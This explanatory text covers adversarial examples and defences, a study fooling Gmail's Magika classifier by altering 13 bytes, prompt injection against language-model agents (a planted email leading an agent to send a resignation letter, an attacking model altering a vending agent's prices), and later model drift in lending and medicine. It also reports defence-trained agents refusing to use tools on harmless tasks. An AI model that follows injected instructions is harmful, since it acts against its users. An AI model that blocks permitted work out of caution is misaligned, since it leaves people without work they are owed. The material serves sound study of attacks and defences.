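Most of the people the parole and lending models misjudged weren't trying to fool them, but models that rely on unexplained patterns can also be fooled deliberately. An applicant who learned how the lender's first model treats a second phone number could get a loan by leaving that field blank. This requires inside knowledge of one unusual input, but an attacker who can slightly change many input values doesn't need it. Such an attacker can make an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong.

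Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition. Take an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a classifier $f$. The attacker may add a change $\delta$, as long as its size stays within a small budget $\varepsilon$. The altered input is an adversarial example if

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne f(x),$$

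and a person would still give it the original label. The budget can limit how much any single pixel changes, or it can limit the total change across the picture. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong answer the model gives. The condition about the original label separates these attacks from the behavior of an applicant who pays off a credit card to raise a score, since paying off the card may make the applicant a better risk.

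### How small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a model that is a simple weighted sum of $n$ inputs. Suppose the attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. All the shifts then push the score the same way, and it moves by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon\,|w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of the weights. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and each pixel shifts by 0.01, the score moves by $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 10$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is two or three of the 256 shades in an ordinary digital picture, which nobody would notice. But if the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in the lender's model, adding 10 to it multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

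Random changes of the same size do very little because most of them cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.1. The deliberate change moves the score a hundred times as far, so a model can pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack. The effect depends on the weights staying the same size as inputs are added. If $m$ shrank in proportion to $1/n$, a bigger picture would be no easier to attack than a small one.

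A neural network has no single list of weights that leads from pixels to a score, but calculus supplies a local substitute. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell$, measures how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used it in place of the weights. Their gradient-sign method makes one change,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\big),$$

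which shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This is training in reverse. Training keeps the picture fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. Later methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

The cat and the turtle that Zittrain mentions date from 2017, when a group of MIT students called LabSix attacked a Google image classifier. It labeled their altered photograph of a cat as guacamole, but turning the picture slightly restored the correct label. The students then searched for a pattern that worked on average over many angles, distances and kinds of lighting, and 3D-printed a turtle with that pattern on its shell. The classifier labeled the turtle as a rifle from most viewpoints, which showed that such attacks could work outside a computer,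 as some people had doubted. That classifier is long out of date, but the underlying problem remains.

### Why the weakness exists

Goodfellow's team attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks. A network can represent very complicated functions, but engineers build it mostly from weighted sums with simple bends between them, because such networks are easy to train. Over a short distance it therefore behaves much like the model with 10,000 weights. The success of the gradient-sign method is good evidence for this view, since a single step based on a straight-line approximation would fail if the network curved sharply. Near-linearity may also explain why an attack built for one network often works on another, because networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights. But attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one, so the explanation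 is incomplete. It also does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the weights are exploitable because they track patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. For example, suppose that the brightness of each pixel in a set of photographs averages 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, on a scale where its random variation has a standard deviation of 1. One pixel is nearly useless for telling the animals apart, but the sum of 10,000 independent pixels averages 200 for cats and −200 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 100. A model that uses the sign of the sum is therefore right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who lowers each pixel of a cat photograph by 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the standard deviation, moves the average sum from 200 to −200, and the model then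 gets only 2.3% of cats right.

The team tested the idea by training a model on wrong labels. They altered each training photograph slightly so that an existing model would assign it to a different class, and labeled it with that class. To a person, the labels looked like nonsense, with dogs labeled as cats and ships as frogs. The team trained a new model on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. With ten classes, guessing would get 10% right. The model got about 63% right when the team had chosen the wrong labels at random. It got about 44% right when they had always replaced each class with the next one on the list, which consistently paired the visible features of each class with the same wrong label.

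The invented cats and dogs show how this is possible. After the attack, a cat photograph has an average pixel of −0.02 and the label "dog". That relationship is correct for real dogs, so a model that learns it will do well on real photographs. The experiment is strong evidence that at least some attacks, though not necessarily all, use patterns that help with ordinary pictures and aren't just flaws in one network.

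A newer explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. A layer with 500 neurons can represent 500 features, such as "fur" or "wheel", without any overlap, by giving each its own direction in a 500-dimensional space. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can fit in many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off the strength of feature $j$, it gets

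$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. The sum is interference from other features. Suppose that "rifle" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features, and that the network ignores any reading below 0.4. An ordinary picture might contain three of those features at full strength, which adds 0.3 and has no effect. An attacker who raises all 100 by just 0.05 adds 0.5, and the network detects a rifle. The adding-up is the same as before, but here it happens among features inside the network.

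In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this with small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Rare features are easier to overlap, so the researchers controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Conversely, training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

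The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust its superposition or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis used a second network, trained to separate a layer's activity into features, and took its errors as a sign of superposition. The errors were smaller for classifiers trained to resist attacks. In the classifier's last layer, pictures altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as normal pictures, which fits the idea that attacks change many features at once. A one-step attack raised the number by only 2%.

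Four months later, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger set of experiments that complicated the account. Training against attacks could raise superposition as well as lower it. The number of features grew to as much as double when a network had to tell only two classes apart, but fell by up to 60% with ten classes. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In one standard network, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. If superposition alone caused the weakness, a network should not be able to become more robust while its superposition increases.

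That shows that less superposition doesn't always mean more safety, but a subtler relationship is still possible. Gorton and Lewis had already noticed that networks with equal amounts of superposition could differ in vulnerability, and suspected that the arrangement of the overlaps also mattered. Both teams count features in real networks with the same kind of imperfect tool.

Stevinson and colleagues claim more modestly that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't required for it. They calculated the best possible attack on a small network from the overlaps among its classes, then ran a standard attack that didn't use that calculation. The two attacks had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, on a scale where random changes score 0. Attacks also carried over from one network to another 98% of the time when the overlaps were arranged alike, but only 5% of the time when they were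 arranged differently. Superposition isn't required because a model with one score and 10,000 weights has no features to overlap and, by the arithmetic above, is still easy to fool.

The cause of adversarial examples is therefore still disputed, although the three explanations are partly about different things and could all be true to some degree. If superposition is the main cause, a network with enough spare capacity might become robust without losing accuracy. If the main cause is that fragile patterns really do predict the label, giving them up will reduce accuracy however large the network is.

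### Training against the worst case

The most successful general defence, adversarial training, doesn't need an answer to that question. Ordinary training looks for a model with a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for one with a low average loss after an attacker has altered each of them as harmfully as the budget allows:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(X+\delta),Y\big)\Big].$$

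The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. In practice, for each batch of examples, a program attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples. An attack with ten steps needs ten extra passes through the network for every pass that updates the weights, so training takes about eleven times as much computing.

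Training a model to resist attacks also lowers its accuracy when nobody attacks. Suppose that in the cat and dog photographs the shape of the ears identifies the animal 90% of the time, and that no small change can disguise that shape. A model trained against shifts of 0.04 has to ignore the brightness of the pixels, because an attacker can completely reverse the brightness pattern. It relies on the ears instead and gets 90% right with or without an attack. The ordinary model gets 97.7% right without an attack and 2.3% with one. Which model is better depends on how often attacks happen, and a test on held-out photographs can't measure that.

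Researchers have tested defences most often on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Ordinary classifiers get nearly all of them right. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of 74% under a standard set of attacks that could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. That was only three points above the previous record, after about a decade of research on a very easy task. They predicted that more computing would bring slow gains that level off near 90%. People also seemed to reach a limit of about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some changes had altered what the picture appeared to show. So some of the remaining failures are not adversarial examples by the usual definition.

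Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a cleverer attack will fail. Certified defences prove that no change within the budget can alter a particular answer. One approach calculates, layer by layer, the highest and lowest value that each neuron could take if every pixel can vary by $\varepsilon$. If the winning class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no attack within the budget can succeed. The ranges tend to widen at every layer, so for a large network they often become too wide to prove anything.

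Another approach, randomized smoothing, works for networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each one and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class would get at least a share $p$ of the votes, the answer can't change as long as the total change is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee extends to $R \approx 0.64$. This is smaller than it sounds. A typical color photograph for a classifier has about 150,000 inputs, and a total change of 0.64 spread evenly over them comes to less than half of one brightness step each. In the 2019 paper that established the method, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures from ImageNet at a radius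 of 0.5, and used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to do so.

### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

A certificate covers only changes up to a set size, and some attackers have no reason to stay within that limit. Heavy changes to a photograph can give the attack away if a person looks at it, but malicious software with 1,000 altered bytes is as harmful as ever if it still runs. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, studied a model in Gmail that faces such attackers. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so a small neural network called Magika identifies each file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specializes in that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the wrong scanner examines it.

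Magika's developers had said openly that they did not design it to resist attacks. But it improved file identification by 12% on a standard measure of accuracy, and Gmail came to depend on it for some kinds of file. Google had also published the model, including its weights. Using that copy, the researchers could fool Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the files. With Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious PDF delivered to their own account, which took more than fooling Magika because Gmail has other checks.

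Retraining Magika and keeping the new weights secret gave only limited protection. Ten-byte attacks built on one version still fooled a separately trained version 35% of the time, and attackers who trained more versions to practice on did nearly as well as if they had the secret weights. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the model was trained against 10-byte changes, and to below 90% when it was trained against 15-byte changes. The model made three times as many mistakes in the first case and more than ten times as many in the second, in a service that scans billions of emails. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training allowed for still succeeded almost every time.

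Google finally adopted a different defence, which lightly scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it. Against this version, an attacker who had trained 512 practice models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file and has little effect on accuracy. It would not stop somebody who obtained the key and the weights, but the team only wanted to make attacks difficult enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system. The defence hides the model's fragile patterns from outsiders without anybody having to identify them, and the model still relies on them.

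Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that criminals have very rarely used gradients to attack a working product. A common explanation is that an easier method usually exists. For language models, that method is writing prompts.

### Why a language model can't separate instructions from data

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate could add hidden text that tells the model to approve the application. The attack works if the model treats the wrong person's words as an instruction, so the change does not have to be small and the text can be in ordinary English.

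SQL injection, an attack on databases, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the program's own command separately from the typed text, so that the database can't run that text as a command. A language model has no separate route for data. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it computes the next token from all of them in the same way. Developers can mark some tokens as data and train the model to give them less authority. This makes the model less likely to follow hidden instructions but, unlike the database fix, doesn't make it impossible.

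For this reason David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection can be, and advises organizations that can't accept the remaining risk not to use a language model for the job. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly describes the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. Atlas is a browser in which an agent can click, type and send messages for the user. In a demonstration, OpenAI planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

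These are expert judgments about how current models work, and nobody has proved that a better design is impossible. But OpenAI's view is more convincing because the company had a commercial reason to be more optimistic. Some outsiders are less hopeful than OpenAI about what it can do in the meantime. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), said that searching for attacks catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic".

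### How often the attacks succeed

Developers have greatly reduced the success rate of attacks. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models, and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In one test it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and canceling other customers' orders. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use its capabilities.

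After this training, only about 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red typed into the chat worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks hidden in content that an agent was processing worked 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for a newer model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 1 in 35 indirect attacks still worked. The indirect rate matters more for agents because anybody can put text on a web page or send an email. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model up to that point on an outside test of indirect attacks.

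A low rate for one attempt can still be a high rate for a persistent attacker. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rate as 33.6% for an attacker with ten attempts and 63% for one with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be

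$$1-0.953^{10} \approx 38\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1-0.953^{100} \approx 99\%.$$

The measured rates are lower than the simple formula gives, especially for a hundred attempts, so attempts are not independent. The model probably resists some attacks nearly every time and is much weaker against others, so an average hides the cases in which attackers usually succeed. OpenAI's and Gray Swan's figures come from different tests, so they can't show whose model is safer.

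Every such rate depends on the skill of the attackers in the test. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Risk Under Pressure* that attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original tests had shown almost no successful attacks. Defenders therefore have to keep finding new attacks and retraining, and OpenAI describes its own work as a continuous loop of this kind. But in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection, thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated with small variations.

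### When a defence damages the agent

Defence training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested agents on 97 harmless office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with a limit of ten steps per task. The agents ran on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with and without training to resist prompt injection. One training method, StruQ, teaches a model to recognize markers that separate instructions from data. Another, SecAlign, trains it to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions. Meta SecAlign is a later version from Meta.

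| Model | Defence training | Failed at the first step | Ended within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

At the first step, an agent has seen only its instructions and the task, so there is nothing suspicious to react to. The models trained with StruQ mostly produced commands that the software could not read, while those trained with SecAlign refused to use their tools. Many then repeated the same failure until they ran out of steps. Mistral ran out of steps on 99% of tasks with SecAlign, compared with 49.5% undefended. The paper's summary compares the 99% with 13% for undefended models, but the 13% is the figure for Llama 3.

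The first-step failures also exaggerate the damage to Llama 3 with StruQ, which failed at the first step on most tasks yet ended 80.4% of them in time, so it must often have recovered. Meta SecAlign barely reduced performance, which shows that defence training doesn't have to ruin an agent. OpenAI likewise says that training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red did not hurt its general performance. Larger models may have more room to learn both skills, although Li and Zhao did not test this.

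Li and Zhao argue that a model trained on examples of attacks can learn a shortcut. It reacts to the words and formats that attacks often contain, without learning what makes an instruction illegitimate. To test this, they collected 289 harmful requests, many of them disguised, and 61 harmless pieces of technical writing with phrases such as "bypass certificate validation". Llama 3 without defence training refused 82.7% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless texts. After StruQ training it refused 37.4% of the harmful requests and 70.5% of the harmless texts, as one would expect from a model that relies on suspicious words. But Li and Zhao chose the examples partly to expose such failures, so the percentages don't indicate how the models would perform on everyday attacks. Many of the requests also tested whether a model would refuse to help with something harmful, which is a different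 skill from ignoring instructions hidden in a document.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Because training can't remove the risk, security specialists increasingly try to limit the harm that a fooled agent can cause. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps refunds instead of expecting its staff to detect every lie. According to OpenAI, filters that look for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. ChatGPT therefore has a separate check for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either blocks the attempt or shows the user the information and asks for permission to send it.

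David C recommends a stricter rule from an online discussion between two developers: while a model is processing someone's material, it should have no more privileges than that person. A model that reads emails from strangers should then have access only to tools that a stranger may use. The rule is easy to enforce with ordinary software and works even if the model is completely fooled. But it would prevent an agent from reading an invoice and paying it, which is the kind of task people want agents for.

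CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep more of that usefulness. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside material but can't use tools. Conventional software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a set of rules, such as sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes an extension for groups of agents that pass work to one another. No attack got through in one set of tests. In another, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with separate safeguards on each agent. The protection depends on the rules, which somebody has to write for each tool. A person can read and check those rules, which nobody can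 yet do with the model's weights.

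## Targets that change over time

A model can start to fail even without anyone attacking it, because the world it predicts changes while its weights stay the same. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is used on. The right response depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $X$ stand for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. There are two ways to split their joint distribution:

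$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

For a lender, $P(X)$ is how common each kind of applicant is, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the chance that an applicant of a given kind defaults. $P(Y)$ is the overall default rate, and $P(X\mid Y)$ is how common each kind of applicant is among those who default or among those who repay. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses these distributions to define three kinds of shift.

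In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. The lender's growing share of self-employed applicants was an example. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X\mid Y)$ does not. During an outbreak, for instance, more people have a disease, but those who have it show the usual symptoms. In concept drift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. If a big employer relocates its staff, a recent change of address stops being a sign of default.

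Label shift overlaps with changes in $P(Y\mid X)$, because a change in how common a disease is also changes what a given symptom implies. But a single number can correct for label shift, which is rarely true of other changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. The speed of a change also matters, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes sudden changes, gradual changes and changes that recur, such as holiday spending.

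A lender can see a change in its inputs as soon as the applications arrive. It can also estimate a label shift without waiting for outcomes if it assumes that defaulters and repayers still look the way they did. Suppose its model flags 60% of future defaulters and 20% of future repayers. When 10% of applicants are future defaulters, the model flags 24% of everyone. If it starts to flag 28%, then under that assumption the share of future defaulters must have doubled to 20%. An influx of unusual applicants could also raise the flagged share, and the lender can't rule this out without outcomes. If concept drift doesn't change the inputs, the lender can't detect it until new labels arrive.

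### Correcting for a change in frequency

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that 30% of the people given a 30% probability have the outcome. Guan and colleagues imagine a model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital where 20% of patients have sepsis adopts the model, it will underestimate the risk.

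By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of sepsis are the overall odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the inputs. Under label shift that evidence is as strong as before, so the correction only has to replace the overall odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{0.20/0.80}{0.10/0.90}.$$

The last factor is 2.25. A score of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 gives 0.96, a probability of about 49%.

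The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the patients, and a measure of ranking can't detect the problem. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't (0.5 is guessing). But decisions that depend on a cut-off do suffer. If a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 4.8%, and defaults double from 10% to 20% in the same way, it would have to refuse everyone whom its old model scores above 2.2%. Until it noticed, it would lose money on the people scored between the two cut-offs, while its AUROC stayed the same.

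### How much credit and fraud models decay

Something similar happened with loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 2013 loans and applied them to 2016 loans. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The best model's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.652 to 0.659, but predicted and actual default rates now differed by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adding one constant to every score's log odds, as in the sepsis example, cut the difference to between 0.5 and 3 points. Models trained on 2016 loans ranked borrowers only slightly better than the old ones.

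The researchers can't tell what caused the rise, because the dataset omits loans that were still open. Borrowers can default at any time, but ordinary repayment takes the full term. Suppose 160 of 1,000 three-year loans will end in default. After 18 months, 80 of those borrowers have defaulted and 200 others have repaid early. The default rate among closed loans is then 80 out of 280, or 29%, although only 16% of all the loans will end in default. The data include neither the length of each loan nor the date of collection, so nobody can check whether omitting open loans affected the figures for 2016. Smaller concept drift could also have gone unnoticed. When the team planted changes of known size, only the largest, which altered 9.2% of the labels, stood out clearly, and only in one of the three kinds of model.

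*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, October 2026) found a much steeper decline in fraud detection. Ozechi trained a detector on the earliest 60% of about 590,000 transactions. The detector looks for transactions that are easy to separate from the rest and doesn't use fraud labels. Over four later periods of equal size, its F1, a score that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The area under its precision-recall curve, which covers every possible alarm threshold, fell by 46%. Ozechi's tests found changes in the inputs and in the fraud rate but no concept drift.

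Retraining on a later period raised F1 by 6% to 10% but didn't stop the decline, and the best score in the last period was 0.22. Even a detector trained on the last period did worse on that period than on the first, so the model's age can't be the main reason for the decline. It seems more likely that later frauds stood out less. The fraud rate was also lower in the last period, 3.8% against 4.3%, but that difference is probably too small to explain a 46% decline. A second model, which Ozechi trained on fraud labels to test for concept drift, ranked later transactions about as well as earlier ones. Much of the decline may therefore be specific to detectors that look only for unusual transactions.

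Each alarm came with a list of the inputs that had contributed most to it. To test these explanations, Ozechi replaced the top five inputs with typical values and measured how far the alarm score moved. For the original detector, the score moved 9% less in the last period than in the first. Ozechi also tested the original detector's explanations on updated detectors. Replacing the inputs listed in the old explanations moved an updated detector's score 72% to 77% as much as replacing those listed in its own, but about 14 times as much as replacing random inputs. A bank that updated its detector but kept the old explanations would be giving partly outdated reasons. The study covers one dataset, one kind of detector and one method of explanation.

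### Decay in medicine

Medical models seem to get worse over the years, at very different rates. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict suicide attempts among mental-health patients at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. It compared old models with ones trained on the current year's records and measured how much of the AUROC above 0.5 the old ones had lost. Models trained on a single year of records lost more than 17% of it after eight years. If a new model scored 0.80, the old one would score about 0.75.

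During those years, American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, and the pandemic began. The codes supplied many of the inputs and also defined the outcome, so some of the loss may reflect a change in how the outcome was labeled. The team's own method, which prepares a model for the worst plausible mixture of patterns from past years, lost only 7.7%. The team acknowledges that this method would not be enough for something truly new.

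*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures how much a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 got worse when used on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis than before and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

Some models hold up well. Guan and colleagues describe models of hospital deaths in Maryland that stayed useful for more than a year, and seven models of kidney injury that kept ranking patients equally well for nine years while their calibration drifted. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model from Duke University's hospitals, at four sites of another health system, where its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The study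 tested a change of place rather than time, but it shows that a model can keep performing well after a large change even if nobody has explained it.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's web searches. Its engineers had compared 50 million common searches with government records of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that fitted best. On held-out data the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, and they were ready a week or two before those figures.

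Google's search-based flu estimates were too low when a new strain arrived in the spring of 2009, and Google revised the model that September. In the winter of 2012 to 2013, the estimates peaked at about twice the official figure. David Lazer and three co-authors reported in Science in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They called the original version of the model "part flu detector, part winter detector", because some of the many searches it could draw on would match the flu season by chance. The engineers had already removed searches about high school basketball for that reason.

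Lazer's team suspected that changes to Google's search engine had caused much of the later error. The company had started suggesting related searches, and listing possible diagnoses when people typed symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead healthy people, or people with a cold, to search for flu. Others blamed heavy news coverage. Google had not published the search terms, so outsiders couldn't settle the question. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

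The searches did contain useful information. Lazer's team found that a forecast based only on official figures from three weeks earlier beat Google's estimates, but that combining the two worked better than either alone. In 2015, researchers at Harvard published ARGO, a method that combines them and recalculates its weights every week. Google also received new labels every week but updated its model only a few times.

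### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a weighted sum with the same fixed weights at every hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports how its alerts changed as COVID-19 arrived. Between three weeks before each health system's first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

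Hospitals had canceled routine operations, so the patients who remained were sicker. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because the study did not measure accuracy.

Epic's sepsis model had done poorly before the pandemic, although people sometimes attribute its failure to drift. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* describes a study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from the label. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined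 sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this input, like the surgical ink around a suspicious mole, reflects a suspicion the doctor already has. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65.

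The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, can be trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. False alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a single national threshold would have worked badly for some hospitals.

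In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the pooled studies mostly covered its older models and pointed to the results for the new one. That is a fair reply, but the new results come from the first two to eighteen months after installation, so they can't show how well the tuned model performs after that. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

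### How monitoring works

The most direct way to monitor a model is to track its errors. Suppose the lender learns the outcomes of 2,000 loans a month, and the model's usual error rate is 8%. Chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 0.6 percentage points (one standard error). An alarm set two standard errors above normal, at 9.2%, will go off by accident about once in four years. If the true error rate rises to 10%, that alarm has an 88% chance of going off in the first month. An alarm set at three standard errors, or 9.8%, gives a false alarm only about once in sixty years, but has a 61% chance of catching the same rise in the first month. A higher threshold therefore reduces false alarms but delays detection, and a team that watches hundreds of models may reasonably choose a different threshold from a team that watches one.

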